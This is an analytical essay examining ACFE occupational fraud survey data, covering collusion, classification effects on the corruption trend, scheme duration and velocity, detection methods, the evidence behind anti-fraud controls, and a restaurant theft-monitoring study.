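ACFE concludes that collusion "can significantly amplify fraud impact", probably in part because several people can get round controls more easily. In the $2.8 million case, if the purchasing manager had needed an honest colleague's approval, that colleague might have asked where the products were. Longer schemes do not explain the effect, since the median duration is 12 months in all three groups.

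But the causation could also run the other way. Many firms let one person approve a small payment but require a second signature for a large one. An employee could then steal $3,000 alone, but would have to recruit or deceive the second signatory to steal $300,000 in a single payment. Large frauds would then involve more people because large payments need a second signature. Such a rule could produce the pattern in the table even if it worked well, by limiting lone thieves to small sums, so the $324,000 figure doesn't show that second-signature rules are useless.

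The link between larger losses and more perpetrators may partly reflect how thoroughly firms investigate. If $9,000 is missing and a clerk confesses, the firm will probably dismiss her and stop there. If $2 million is missing, it is more likely to pay someone to read months of emails, and that person may find the two colleagues who helped. In some cases recorded as having one perpetrator, there may have been others nobody looked for.

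Losses also differ by rank. The median loss is $475,000 when the perpetrator is an owner or executive and $50,000 when the perpetrator is a staff-level employee. Executives can order subordinates to help, so they may collude more often than other staff. If they do, part of the apparent effect of accomplices comes from having a senior person in the group.

The last column of the table roughly tests whether collusion multiplies losses. Two people took $62,500 each, barely more than one person took alone. For groups of three or more, the figure depends on the size of the groups, which ACFE doesn't report. It would be $108,000 each if every group had exactly three people, and $54,000, the same as for a lone thief, if the average were six. Dividing medians like this is crude, but the figures are compatible with the simple explanation that each additional thief takes about as much as the first.

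ACFE could get much closer to an answer by comparing cases of the same type, committed by people of the same rank, with and without accomplices. Its questionnaire covers all three points, but ACFE has not published this comparison. Collusion probably makes some frauds larger, but nobody knows how much of the sixfold difference it explains.

### Has corruption risen from 10% to 45% of cases?

In its press release for the 2026 edition, ACFE (2026) repeats its claim of a significant rise since 1996 and quotes its chief executive on "some staggering increases" over the period. The release mentions no change in method. The 2026 edition has a footnote on how ACFE collected the 1996 cases but not on how it classified them, which matters more.

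The starting figure is uncertain. ACFE put corruption at "about 10%" of cases in 1996, but a table in the 2002 edition comparing the two studies gives 14.8% for 1996, and ACFE doesn't explain the difference. If the higher figure is right, the share has tripled since 1996 rather than more than quadrupled.

The editions in between show when the increase happened. The third column below adds up the shares of the three main categories, which shows how freely ACFE put cases in more than one:

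| Edition | Where the cases come from | Sum of the three categories | Corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | United States | 100% | 14.8% |
| 2002 | United States | 104% | 12.8% |
| 2004 | United States | 131% | 30.1% |
| 2006 | United States | 133% | 30.8% |
| 2024 | 138 countries and territories | 142% | 48% |
| 2026 | 143 countries and territories | 141% | 45% |

Reported corruption fell slightly between 1996 and 2002, then more than doubled in the next edition, two years later. All the cases still came from the United States, so the addition of new countries does not explain the increase. American employees are unlikely to have become twice as corrupt in that time.

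ACFE's counting method is a much better explanation. According to a footnote in the 2002 edition, ACFE classified schemes in 1996 "by primary method only", so each case got one label. The purchasing manager with the $2.8 million in fake invoices could count as asset misappropriation or corruption, but not both. In 2002 ACFE allowed several labels per case but rarely used more than one, judging by the sum of 104%, and by 2004 it often did.

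If extra labels caused the jump, the other categories should have risen as well. Of the ten types of fraud that ACFE compares between 2002 and 2004, nine rose. Cash larceny went from 6.9% to 20.7% and theft of noncash assets from 9.0% to 20.5%. Only skimming fell, from 24.7% to 24.4%. A real shift towards corruption would have left most of the other types flat or falling.

ACFE also changed its survey in 2004, replacing a six-page questionnaire with an online one and no longer requiring that all legal proceedings had ended. The share of respondents who called themselves fraud examiners rose from 28% to 48%, and specialists may be better at spotting a kickback behind a false invoice. These changes may have contributed, but the distribution of losses hardly moved, which suggests examiners were reporting much the same sort of case as before.

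In 2006 ACFE began asking examiners for their largest case instead of any one case. This should have raised corruption's share of reported cases, since corruption has a higher median loss than asset misappropriation, but the share rose by less than one percentage point.

Most of the later increase comes from countries that joined the study from 2010 onwards. ACFE (2012) already included cases from nearly 100 countries. The overall share of cases involving corruption rose by about 17 points between 2006 and 2024, to 48%. In the United States and Canada it was 35% in the 2024 edition, only four points above the American figure for 2006, and with samples of this size that difference could easily be due to chance. The 2026 edition changes little, since the lowest share for any region is 33%.

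To compare 2026 fairly with 1996, each 2026 case would also need a single label. Corruption was the only category in 8% of the 2026 cases, and those would certainly keep the label. Another 37% involved both corruption and another category, and how many of them would count as corruption depends on which method an examiner considers primary. The comparable figure for 2026 is therefore between 8% and 45%. Both estimates for 1996 fall within that range, so it isn't certain that the share has risen.

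There is some evidence of a real increase. Cases of corruption alone made up 3% of the total in 2006 and 8% in 2026. Extra labels can't explain that rise, because a case with a second label is no longer counted in this group. The new countries might explain it, but ACFE doesn't publish this figure by region. For the 2002 edition, examiners described in their own words how each of the 663 frauds worked. If ACFE still has those descriptions, it could run a better test by classifying them again under today's rules to see how much of the increase remains.

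## How long schemes last and how losses grow

Half of the frauds in the 2026 edition went on for at least a year before anyone discovered them. ACFE measures duration from the start of a scheme to its detection. If a salesman began padding his mileage in January 2023 and his firm found out in July 2024, the scheme lasted 18 months, even if he claimed honestly in some of them. That is also the median for expense reimbursement fraud, compared with 14 months for billing schemes and 12 for corruption:

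| Scheme | Median duration (months) | Median loss | Loss per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial statement fraud | 24 | $1,000,000 | $41,700 |
| Expense reimbursements | 18 | $35,000 | $1,900 |
| Billing | 14 | $90,000 | $6,400 |
| Check and payment tampering | 13 | $114,000 | $8,800 |
| Payroll | 13 | $63,000 | $4,800 |
| Corruption | 12 | $150,000 | $12,500 |
| Theft of noncash assets | 12 | $75,000 | $6,300 |
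| Skimming | 12 | $45,000 | $3,800 |
| Cash larceny | 12 | $45,000 | $3,800 |
| Register disbursements | 12 | $14,000 | $1,200 |
| Cash on hand | 9 | $20,000 | $2,200 |
| All cases | 12 | $104,000 | $9,400 |

### Why expense fraud is slow and long

Expense fraud has the second-smallest loss per month and the second-longest duration. In its 2020 edition, ACFE treated the slow pace as an advantage for employers, who have "more time to uncover these schemes before losses become significant". But a slow loss also gives employers less reason to look. One invented business trip a month could cost a firm $1,900 and would sit among dozens of genuine trips, so an auditor with limited time will sensibly check a $40,000 invoice instead.

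The survey probably exaggerates the pattern because examiners report their largest case, which is seldom a small fraud. An expense scheme that costs $1,900 a month takes about 18 months to reach $35,000, while corruption that costs $12,500 a month takes less than three. Short expense frauds are therefore largely missing from the data, and the typical padded claim may be discovered well before 18 months.

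Fraud by executives may also raise the reported duration of expense schemes, because executives' cases involve expense fraud unusually often and last nearly twice as long as the average.

Schemes that take little money each month don't always last long, however. Register disbursements cost even less per month than expense fraud, and firms discover them after 12 months. Thefts of cash on hand last only nine months. Tills record who entered each refund, and someone usually counts the cash, but there is no similar count for client dinners. Financial statement fraud causes the largest loss per month and also lasts the longest.

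### How ACFE calculates velocity

ACFE calls the loss per month a scheme's velocity. According to the 2020 edition, ACFE divided the loss in each case by the number of months the scheme lasted. But the published velocity for each type of scheme is the median loss divided by the median duration, not the median of the results for individual cases. For billing, $90,000 ÷ 14 months is $6,429, and the published velocity is $6,400. The same division reproduces the figures for all eleven types in the table and all eleven in the 2020 edition.

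Dividing the median loss by the median duration can give a very different answer from calculating each case's monthly loss and taking the median. Suppose there are three cases, with losses of $60,000 over 2 months, $12,000 over 12 months and $180,000 over 18 months. The median loss is $60,000 and the median duration is 12 months, which gives $5,000 a month. The monthly losses in the three cases are $30,000, $1,000 and $10,000, so their median is $10,000.

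Dividing the median loss by the median duration gives $8,667 a month ($104,000 ÷ 12), not the published overall figure of $9,400. The two also differed in earlier editions. In 2024 the division gives $12,083, but ACFE published $9,900. In 2022 it gives $9,750, but ACFE published $8,300, which it called the "median velocity for all cases". The overall figure is therefore probably a true median of monthly losses, while the figures for each scheme are not. This makes $8,700 a better comparison than $9,400 for expense fraud's $1,900, because it is calculated the same way.

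### Does each extra month cost $9,400?

ACFE interprets the overall velocity as the cost of delay, so that every month a fraud continued undetected added $9,400 to the loss. It also publishes losses by duration, which seem to support this. The last column below divides the median loss by the midpoint of each band:

| Duration | Share of cases | Median loss | Loss per month at midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
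| Up to 6 months | 33% | $40,000 | $11,400 |
| 7–12 months | 23% | $100,000 | $10,500 |
| 13–18 months | 9% | $150,000 | $9,700 |
| 19–24 months | 13% | $168,000 | $7,800 |
| 25–36 months | 9% | $250,000 | $8,200 |
| 37–48 months | 4% | $429,000 | $10,100 |
| 49–60 months | 4% | $800,000 | $14,700 |
| Over 60 months | 5% | $1,115,000 | – |

Each row of the table contains different frauds by different people, so the table doesn't show how a single fraud grows. If a clerk steals $5,000 a month for 8 months and an executive steals $20,000 a month for 24, their employers lose $40,000 and $480,000. The second scheme lasts 16 months longer and costs $440,000 more, or $27,500 for each extra month. But one more month would cost the clerk's employer $5,000 and the executive's $20,000.

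Some frauds do all their damage at once. If an employee gets the firm to pay one false invoice for $60,000 and an auditor finds it six months later, the velocity is $10,000 a month, but finding it a month earlier would have saved nothing, except perhaps by making the money easier to recover. Other frauds speed up as the thief gains confidence. One government employee charged another $4,500 to her official card after nobody noticed her first purchases. In such cases the last months cost more than the average month, so earlier detection saves more than the velocity suggests.

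The "largest case" rule distorts the table as well. A scheme that lasted three months is likely to be an examiner's largest case only if it took a lot of money quickly. The $40,000 in the first row is therefore probably too high for short frauds in general, and the difference between short and long frauds may be larger than the table shows.

Even if the table is taken at face value, the loss per additional month varies widely. The median loss rises by only $18,000 between the third and fourth rows, or $3,000 for each month of difference, but by about $31,000 a month between the sixth and seventh. To measure what delay costs, ACFE would have to ask examiners how much the perpetrator took in each month or year of a case. The published figures do show that the longest frauds are usually expensive, which is a good reason to look for them, but a firm can't use the figures to work out what it would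 save by finding its own fraud a month earlier.

### A simple model of detection

A small model makes the link between time and money easier to see. Suppose an employee takes the same amount, *v*, every month until the firm detects the scheme after *T* months. The loss is

*L* = *v* × *T*

Suppose also that the chance of detection, *h*, is the same in every month, however long the scheme has already lasted. The probability that the scheme is still running after *t* months is then about e^(−*ht*). The median duration is the point where this probability equals one half:

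e^(−*ht*) = 0.5, so *t* = ln 2 ÷ *h* ≈ 0.693 ÷ *h*

A median of 18 months therefore implies a detection chance of about 3.9% a month, 14 months implies 5.0%, and 12 months implies 5.8%. (The formula treats time as continuous. If detection could happen only once a month, the chances for 18 and 12 months would be 3.8% and 5.6%.)

The average duration is 1 ÷ *h* months, which is longer than the median because a few schemes run for many years. For expense fraud, the average is 26 months, and at $1,944 a month the average loss is about $50,000. If a firm raised its monthly chance of detection from 3.9% to 5.8%, the median duration would fall from 18 months to 12, and the median loss from $35,000 to about $23,000.

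The model fits the durations surprisingly well. With a 5.8% chance of detection each month, 29% of schemes should end within six months and 3% should last more than five years. The actual shares are 33% and 5%. Both are higher than the model predicts, which suggests that some frauds are easier to find than others. The yearly detection rates also suggest this. Firms detected 56% of schemes in the first year, half of the remainder in the second, 41% of what was left in the third, and 31% in the fourth. The rate rises to 44% in the fifth year, but by then few cases remain and rounding matters a lot. The rate can fall even if no individual fraud becomes harder to find as it ages, because the clumsy ones are caught first.

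The model is less accurate about the size of losses. Its average loss for expense fraud is less than half the $113,000 that ACFE reports, mainly because it assumes that all thieves take the same amount, when real amounts vary.

The model also treats the chance of detection as independent of the amount stolen. An employee who doubles his false claims from $1,900 to $3,800 a month may well attract more attention. If his chance of detection doubles too, the average loss stays at $50,000, because he takes twice as much for half as long. The model also leaves out people who stop on their own or leave the firm. ACFE measures duration up to detection, so its figures can include months with no theft.

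The most serious problem is that the survey includes only discovered frauds. Suppose that for every two discovered frauds, one is never discovered. Half of all frauds would then equal three quarters of the discovered ones. In the table above, 65% of discovered schemes had ended by 18 months and 78% by 24 months, so the median for all frauds would be between 19 and 24 months instead of 12. If as many frauds stayed hidden as were discovered, firms would never find more than half of them, and the 5.8% would apply only to the frauds they eventually find.

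Asking for the largest case creates a bias in the opposite direction, because longer schemes usually take more. In the extreme case where every thief takes the same amount per month, an examiner's largest case is also her longest. By the formula from the first section, the longest of five cases is typically at the 87th percentile, which in this model is about three times the median duration. A reported duration of 12 months would then imply a median of only about four months among all the cases she investigated. The true effect must be smaller, because thieves differ greatly in how much they take. It is hard to say which of the two biases is larger, so the 3.9% and 5.8% are best used to compare schemes, and even then with caution.

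New methods of fraud also make the durations of schemes harder to interpret. A scheme using a method that first became possible in January 2024 could have lasted at most 21 months by September 2025, when the survey closed, however well the employee hid it.

### The trend from 2016 to 2026

Over the past decade, both the median duration and the median loss have fallen by about a third:

| Edition | Median duration (months) | Median loss | Overall velocity | Cases from the US and Canada |
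|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 18 | $150,000 | – | – |
| 2018 | 16 | $130,000 | – | – |
| 2020 | 14 | $125,000 | $8,300 | 46% |
| 2022 | 12 | $117,000 | $8,300 | 36% |
| 2024 | 12 | $145,000 | $9,900 | 38% |
| 2026 | 12 | $104,000 | $9,400 | 43% |

In the model, duration and loss would both fall if firms detected fraud sooner while thieves went on taking the same amount each month. But the two figures didn't fall together. All of the fall in duration had happened by 2022, and the loss then rose by 24% before dropping by 28%.

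ACFE attributes the rise to the pandemic. The 2024 edition covers frauds that examiners investigated between January 2022 and September 2023. Since a typical fraud lasts 12 months, ACFE reasoned that most of these frauds "likely occurred during the height of the COVID-19 pandemic". Examiners said at least one pandemic-related factor contributed to 53% of the cases, most often staffing changes (43%) or changes to operational processes (37%). Losses rose in all three main categories, by 20% for asset misappropriation, 29% for financial statement fraud and 33% for corruption.

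This is plausible, but the timing doesn't fit well. Half of the schemes lasted 12 months or less, and a 12-month scheme discovered in early 2023 began in early 2022, when the worst disruption was over in many countries. The 2022 edition covers investigations from January 2020 to September 2021, and its median loss was lower than in any of the three editions before it, though many of those frauds must have begun before the pandemic. Comparing losses in cases with and without a pandemic-related factor would be a better test, but ACFE's summary of the pandemic's effects doesn't include that comparison.

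Chance might explain part of the rise. If we treat the cases as a random sample and interpolate between the quartiles on a logarithmic scale, the 95% intervals are roughly $101,000 to $135,000 for 2022, $124,000 to $168,000 for 2024 and $92,000 to $120,000 for 2026. The rise in 2024 is about as large as chance could easily produce, and the fall since then is larger.

ACFE doesn't adjust its long-term trend for inflation, so the median loss has fallen by more in real terms than the 31% in the table. If prices had risen by 30% over the decade, for example, $104,000 in 2026 would be worth $80,000 in 2016 dollars, a fall of 47% from the 2016 median. Inflation also accounts for some of the increase between 2022 and 2024.

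The mix of cases also changes between editions. The share from the United States and Canada rose from 38% to 43% between the 2024 and 2026 editions, while the share from Asia-Pacific, where losses tend to be larger, fell from 11% to 7%. This seems to matter little, because averaging the 2026 regional medians with the 2024 shares as weights gives a result only about 2% higher than with the 2026 shares. The falling share of frauds committed mainly by owners and executives may matter more, because these are by far the largest and longest. They made up 23% of cases in the 2022 edition and 16% in the 2026 edition.

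The median length of a scheme has stayed at 12 months since 2022, and there is only weak evidence that schemes have become shorter since then. The share lasting more than two years fell from 29% in the 2020 edition to 24% in 2022, rose to 26% in 2024 and fell to 22% in 2026. The median could have stayed at 12 months even if many schemes became somewhat shorter, because examiners probably often answer "a year" when they don't know the exact length.

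### Rank and duration

How long a fraud lasts varies more with the perpetrator's rank than it does among most types of scheme. In the 2026 edition, frauds by ordinary employees lasted a median of 8 months, those by managers 14 months, and those by owners and executives 23 months. In the model, these medians correspond to monthly detection chances of 8.7%, 5.0% and 3.0%.

An executive's fraud costs nine and a half times as much as an employee's ($475,000 against $50,000). The executive's scheme lasts 2.9 times as long and takes 3.3 times as much per month, so duration and monthly loss contribute about equally to the gap. A manager's fraud costs two and a half times as much as an employee's, and more of that difference comes from the scheme's longer duration than from its higher monthly loss.

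Executives can approve larger payments, and the people best placed to notice something odd often work for them. Examiners named the overriding of controls as the main weakness in 19–20% of cases at every rank. They blamed a poor "tone at the top" in 20% of executives' cases, more often than in other cases. Length of service may also play a part, because people can't steal from a firm for longer than they have worked there, and few become executives in their first year.

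Differences between industries in how long frauds last can partly reflect the rank of the people who commit them. Frauds at banks last a median of 8 months. Ordinary employees committed 59% of the reported bank frauds, compared with 41% of frauds overall, and executives committed only 9%. Banks may well have better controls, but the short median must also be partly due to the larger share of junior offenders.

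Rank also shows where detection has become faster since 2020:

| Median duration (months) | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 12 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Managers | 18 | 16 | 18 | 14 |
| Owners and executives | 24 | 18 | 24 | 23 |

Employees' frauds have become a third shorter, and managers' frauds somewhat shorter. The figure for owners and executives fell to 18 months in 2022 but was back at 24 in the next edition. Theirs is the smallest of the three groups, with about 330 cases in 2026, so a change of a few months between editions means little. Over the whole period, there is no sign that firms have become much quicker at catching owners and executives, who cause the largest losses.

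## How schemes are uncovered and what controls are worth

Tips uncovered 43% of the frauds in the 2026 edition, nearly three times as many as internal audit, the next most common method. Software that monitors transactions uncovered 3%. ACFE asks how each fraud first came to light:

| Initial detection | Share of cases | Median duration (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Tip | 43% | 12 |
| Internal audit | 15% | 12 |
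| Management review | 13% | 12 |
| Document examination | 5% | 12 |
| Account reconciliation | 5% | 8 |
| By accident | 4% | 12 |
| Automated transaction or data monitoring | 3% | 7 |
| External audit | 2% | 18 |
| Surveillance or monitoring | 2% | 6 |
| Notification by law enforcement | 2% | 24 |
| Confession | 1% | 14 |
| Other | 5% | – |

The 3% probably understates how much fraud software prevents or helps detect. If a program blocks a duplicate claim before the firm pays it, there is no loss and usually no investigation. If it catches a scheme in its second month, the loss is unlikely to be the largest an examiner has investigated in two years. When an auditor follows up an alert and finds a fraud, the examiner may well credit internal audit.

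### Who gives the tips

Employees gave 55% of the tips, customers 21% and vendors 11%, while 14% were anonymous. Employees' tips therefore uncovered about 24% of all the frauds, more than either internal audit or management review.

Vendors' tips uncovered only about 5% of schemes, but they may matter more in purchasing. The vendor who pays a kickback will keep quiet, but a builder who keeps losing rigged tenders has a good reason to complain and may know things about the winner that the firm doesn't.

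Only 53% of tips came through a hotline or other formal reporting mechanism, according to ACFE's 2024 edition. Whistleblowers who don't use one most often tell their direct supervisor (32% in the 2026 edition), which is a problem if the supervisor is committing the fraud. Those who do use one increasingly report in writing. In the 2026 edition, 46% used an online form, 34% email and 23% the telephone.

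Neither the 2024 nor the 2026 edition breaks detection down by type of scheme, so there is no figure for how expense or billing frauds come to light. The published data don't show, for example, whether expense schemes more often end because a clerk notices a duplicate receipt or because a colleague gets fed up and reports them.

Tips tended to uncover a larger share of frauds in regions where corruption was more common, with a correlation of about 0.9 across the eight regions. In the United States and Canada, 33% of cases involved corruption and tips uncovered 36% of frauds. In Western Europe, the figures were 44% and 38%. In each of the other six regions, at least 56% of cases involved corruption and tips uncovered between 45% and 54% of frauds.

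We would expect this if kickbacks leave little for an auditor to find in the paperwork. But eight regions are a tiny sample, and they differ in other ways. For instance, 66% of victims in the United States and Canada had a hotline, compared with 84% in Eastern Europe and Western and Central Asia.

### Are some methods faster than others?

Frauds detected through surveillance had lasted a median of 6 months, compared with 24 months for those the firm learned of from the police. ACFE concludes that active methods can uncover fraud up to four times faster than passive ones, such as accidental discovery, confessions and police notifications.

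The table only partly supports this. ACFE counts internal audit, management review and document examination as active methods, but frauds found these ways lasted a median of 12 months, the same as frauds found by accident. The faster active methods, account reconciliation, automated monitoring and surveillance, together uncovered about 10% of the cases.

A more basic problem with reading these durations as the speed of a method is that a rare method can have the same median duration as a common one. Suppose that in every month of a fraud there is a 4% chance that someone reports it and a 1% chance that the police find it. The total chance of detection is 5% a month, so by the model in the section on duration, the median fraud lasts about 14 months. The median for frauds that the police find is also about 14 months, because the police account for one in five of the frauds that end in any given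 month, whether that is the second month or the fortieth.

So the gap between 6 and 24 months most likely comes from differences between the frauds. Cameras tend to cover tills and stockrooms, where theft is visible, so installing them is unlikely to reveal kickbacks within six months. The police may come across a fraud while investigating a supplier or a bank account, after everyone inside the firm has missed it.

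If a new method works, it should shorten frauds in general, including those uncovered by a tip. To test this, we have to compare how long frauds last at firms that use the method and at firms that don't.

### Conflicting loss figures

The 2026 edition also gives the median loss for each detection method in two places, and the figures disagree. A chart puts the highest median, for frauds reported by the police, at $890,000, while the statistical table at the end of the chapter has $500,000. The table gives $138,000 each for tips, internal audit and automated monitoring, a figure that isn't in the chart. ACFE's methodology doesn't explain the difference. In the 2024 edition, the chart and the table agree for all eleven methods.

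The 2026 table seems to be missing many cases. It lists 341 frauds uncovered by tips, or 33% of its 1,044 cases, although tips uncovered 43% of frauds in the study. In the 2024 table, tips accounted for 716 of 1,642 cases, or 44%. The missing cases don't seem to be a random selection, because nine of the eleven medians in the 2026 table are above the study's overall median of $104,000, compared with five of eleven in the chart. The chart is therefore probably closer to the full data, but neither is a good basis for ranking methods by loss until ACFE explains the discrepancy.

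### The comparison of 18 controls

ACFE asks examiners which of 18 anti-fraud controls the victim had in place when the fraud occurred. For each control, it then compares the median loss at organisations that had it with the median at those that didn't. These are 11 of the 18, with the corresponding gap from the 2024 edition:

| Control | Victims that had it | Median loss with it | Median loss without it | Gap, 2026 | Gap, 2024 |
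|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management review | 71% | $84,000 | $186,000 | 55% | 60% |
| Proactive data monitoring | 49% | $70,000 | $150,000 | 53% | 50% |
| Code of conduct | 88% | $100,000 | $200,000 | 50% | 40% |
| Surprise audits | 44% | $74,000 | $149,000 | 50% | 63% |
| Job rotation or mandatory vacation | 27% | $65,000 | $128,000 | 49% | 23% |
| Employee support programs | 63% | $80,000 | $125,000 | 36% | 33% |
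| Hotline | 73% | $100,000 | $150,000 | 33% | 50% |
| Internal audit department | 80% | $100,000 | $150,000 | 33% | 43% |
| Anti-fraud policy | 65% | $90,000 | $126,000 | 29% | 50% |
| Dedicated fraud department | 54% | $100,000 | $125,000 | 20% | 41% |
| Rewards for whistleblowers | 14% | $100,000 | $108,000 | 7% | 24% |

ACFE mostly says that controls are "associated with" lower losses, which is accurate. But it also calls the controls with the largest gaps the "most effective" and says that on average the presence of a control "reduced fraud losses by more than one-third". The comparison can't support that claim about cause and effect.

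The most suspicious row is the one for employee support programs, which might offer counselling for debt or addiction. They can't spot a false invoice, and organisations with and without them took equally long to discover fraud (12 months), even though ACFE's text says that all 18 controls were associated with faster detection. Yet losses were 36% lower at organisations with these programs. That is a larger difference than for hotlines or internal audit departments, and close to the 37% average for all 18 controls. Support programs may keep a few people from stealing, but they seem unlikely to make the remaining frauds a third smaller. A better explanation is that organisations that pay for counselling also tend to have good managers, auditors and software.

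The same goes for the other controls. A firm with surprise audits usually also has a code of conduct and a hotline, so each of the 18 comparisons is largely the same comparison between well-run and badly run organisations. The gaps can't all be separate effects of the controls, because multiplying them would imply that a firm that adopted all 18 would reduce a $200,000 fraud to about $36.

### What the comparison doesn't adjust for

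ACFE does not adjust for an organisation's size, which is closely related to which controls it has. Of organisations with fewer than 100 employees, 24% had a hotline, compared with 85% of larger ones. By my arithmetic, small organisations make up about 58% of the victims without a hotline and 7% of those with one.

Organisation size explains little of the gap in losses between organisations with and without hotlines. The median loss was $126,000 at small organisations and roughly $110,000 at larger ones. Weighting these figures by the mix of sizes in each group gives a difference of about $8,000, while the actual gap is $50,000. Averaging medians is crude, but size alone is unlikely to be the main explanation.

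The perpetrator's rank probably matters more, because executives' frauds are so much larger. In ACFE's 2024 figures, the median loss was 50% lower at organisations that gave managers and executives fraud training. The gap was smaller within each rank: 17% for frauds by ordinary employees ($50,000 against $60,000), 17% for frauds by managers ($155,000 against $187,000) and 48% for frauds by owners and executives. Part of the overall gap therefore seems to arise because executives commit a larger share of the reported frauds at organisations without the training. ACFE could publish the same breakdown for every control.

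It also doesn't adjust for the type of scheme. A chain of shops may use surprise audits because its employees handle cash, and thefts of cash on hand are small with or without audits.

Examiners' hindsight could also widen the gaps, because examiners have to judge whether a control that failed was "in place". After a $2 million loss, an examiner may decide that the firm had no real management review, even if a manager signed every invoice. Asking about controls at the time of the fraud was sensible, since 80% of the victims changed their controls afterwards, but it doesn't remove the need for that judgment.

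For some controls, the bias may be in the opposite direction. A firm with its own fraud department investigates more cases, so the "largest case" rule raises its reported losses. This might be why the gap for dedicated fraud departments is only 20%.

The gaps aren't precise either. Between 2024 and 2026, the gap for job rotation rose from 23% to 49%, while the gap for anti-fraud policies fell from 50% to 29%. Round medians contribute to the imprecision. The 33% gap for hotlines is the difference between medians of $100,000 and $150,000, and three other controls have the same two medians.

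### Why prevention is invisible

Every organisation in the data suffered a fraud, so a firm where a control prevented all theft never appears. This hides part of the control's benefit and can even make a good control look harmful.

Suppose a group of firms without surprise audits suffers five frauds, costing $20,000, $40,000, $100,000, $200,000 and $400,000. The median is $100,000 and the total is $760,000. If surprise audits had deterred the two smallest frauds and had no effect on the others, the firms would have lost $700,000 instead. But the median of the three remaining frauds would be $200,000, so in ACFE's comparison surprise audits would appear to double the loss.

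The opposite can happen when a control finds frauds that nobody would otherwise have noticed. If a hotline uncovers two more frauds of $5,000 each, the median loss for the seven known frauds is $40,000. That looks like a 60% reduction, although the original five cost as much as before.

The detection figures give another reason to doubt that data monitoring caused the 53% gap in median losses. Automated monitoring uncovered 3% of all frauds, and 49% of victims had proactive data monitoring. Even if all those detections happened at organisations with monitoring, they made up only about 6% of the frauds there. If each of these frauds would otherwise have been larger than the median, and monitoring made all of them small, the median would fall by about 30%, given the spread of losses in the study. Direct detections therefore can't explain the gap, though monitoring may also help indirectly,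 for example by giving auditors better leads or making thieves more cautious.

### Evidence from restaurants

Much better evidence on monitoring comes from American restaurants. *Cleaning House* (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2013) studied 392 restaurants in five chains that installed Restaurant Guard, a program that looks for theft in till records and sends managers a weekly report naming the servers involved.

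The most common theft in the data was a trick called the wagon wheel. A customer orders an iced tea, pays cash and leaves. The server then moves the tea in the system to the bill of a new customer who has also ordered one. Both customers pay, but the restaurant has a record of only one tea, and the server keeps the money for the other. Servers also cancelled items, or marked them as free, after customers had paid for them.

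The restaurants installed the software at different times, which let the researchers separate its effect from other changes during the same period. NCR, which sells the software, sent its installation team from place to place, and its managers said the order had nothing to do with how much servers were stealing. The researchers could therefore use the restaurants still waiting to estimate what would have happened without the software.

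The method is called difference-in-differences. Imagine that weekly theft falls from $110 to $80 at a restaurant that has just installed the program, and from $110 to $104 over the same weeks at one that is still waiting. The first fell by $30, but $6 of that would probably have happened anyway, so the estimated effect is $24. Pierce and colleagues did this for all restaurants and weeks at once with a regression:

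*Y*ᵢₜ = *α*ᵢ + *β* × *TREATED*ᵢₜ + *γ*ₜ + *ε*ᵢₜ

Here *Y*ᵢₜ is the theft (or revenue) at restaurant *i* in week *t*. The term *α*ᵢ accounts for lasting differences between restaurants, *γ*ₜ accounts for whatever affected all of them in a given week, and *ε*ᵢₜ is the remaining noise. *TREATED*ᵢₜ is 1 once the restaurant has the software and 0 before, so *β* is the estimated effect of the software.

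NCR also ran its algorithm on sales records from before each installation. This let the researchers measure theft in the same way whether or not the managers knew about it, which ACFE can't do.

After installation, the theft the software could identify fell by 22%, or about $24 a week per restaurant. Weekly revenue rose by $2,975, about 7%, and drink sales rose by 10.5%. The weekly reduction in theft grew from $7 in the first month to $48 in the third. Some restaurants had less than three months of data, so the later figure partly reflects a different set of restaurants.

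The improvement came from existing servers changing their behavior, not from replacing dishonest staff. Pierce and colleagues compared each server before and after installation and found a fall of 5 to 6 cents an hour, enough to account for the whole effect. Most managers were reluctant to fire the people named in the reports, because there were so many and training new servers is expensive. Instead, they seem to have told staff about the software. Servers with a record of theft were more likely to leave, apparently by choice.

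Revenue rose by about 120 times as much as measured theft fell, perhaps because servers worked harder to earn in tips what they could no longer steal. The average tip rose slightly, by 0.3 percentage points. The software flags only the most blatant thefts, so it may also have stopped much more theft than it recorded. *Cleaning House*, in its journal version (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2015), also considers whether servers responded to a sense of fairness or felt more closely watched in general.

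One weakness is that the software's seller supplied both the data and the account of how it scheduled installations. The researchers found that installation dates were only weakly related to earlier theft and revenue. They also repeated the analysis 60 times with randomly reassigned dates, and at most one or two of these runs produced a significant effect for any given outcome. A harder problem is that servers may have switched to tricks the software didn't look for, in which case real theft fell by less than 22%. The higher revenue makes it unlikely that they simply replaced one kind of theft with another.

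We can't compare the 22% directly with ACFE's 53%. The restaurant figure is the change in weekly theft across all restaurants, including those with little or none, while ACFE's is a difference in the median cost of discovered frauds. Still, the restaurant study is much stronger evidence that monitoring reduces theft. It also shows that people steal less when they know someone is checking, a benefit ACFE's data would not capture.

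The thefts in the study resemble the Fraud Tree's register disbursements. They were small and frequent, which makes a change easy to measure. A few large kickbacks spread over several years would be much harder to study this way, but expense claims seem better suited. A firm with 200 branches could switch on a check for duplicate claims in a few branches each month, run the same check on old claims, and compare the branches.

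Pierce and colleagues also mention a field experiment in call centres by Nagin and co-authors, in which a higher risk of audit led some workers to fabricate fewer donation reports. They consider that study's true experimental design an advantage over their own.

### How much do hotlines add?

Hotlines account for only part of the 43% of frauds that tips uncover, because people also report fraud where there is no hotline. In the 2024 edition, organisations with a hotline were nearly twice as likely as others to detect fraud through a tip. Since 71% of victims had a hotline, the overall figure of 43% implies that tips uncovered about 50% of the frauds at organisations with a hotline and 25% at those without.

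Even the additional 25 points may not represent frauds that would otherwise have stayed hidden. These are shares of discovered frauds, so if tips account for a larger share, other methods must account for a smaller one. For example, an employee may report in March a fraud that an auditor would have found in June. That would still be useful, but much less so than finding a fraud that would have gone on for years.

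A study could compare subsidiaries of one company that open hotlines at different times. It would need to measure an outcome that doesn't depend on anyone reporting fraud, such as missing stock or the prices paid to suppliers, because a good hotline may raise the number of reports while the amount of fraud is falling.

### The weaknesses examiners blame

ACFE also asks examiners to name the main weakness that contributed to the fraud. In the 2026 edition, 33% named a lack of internal controls, 19% an override of existing controls and 18% a lack of management review. Another 7% named poor tone at the top, and 7% a lack of competent people in oversight roles.

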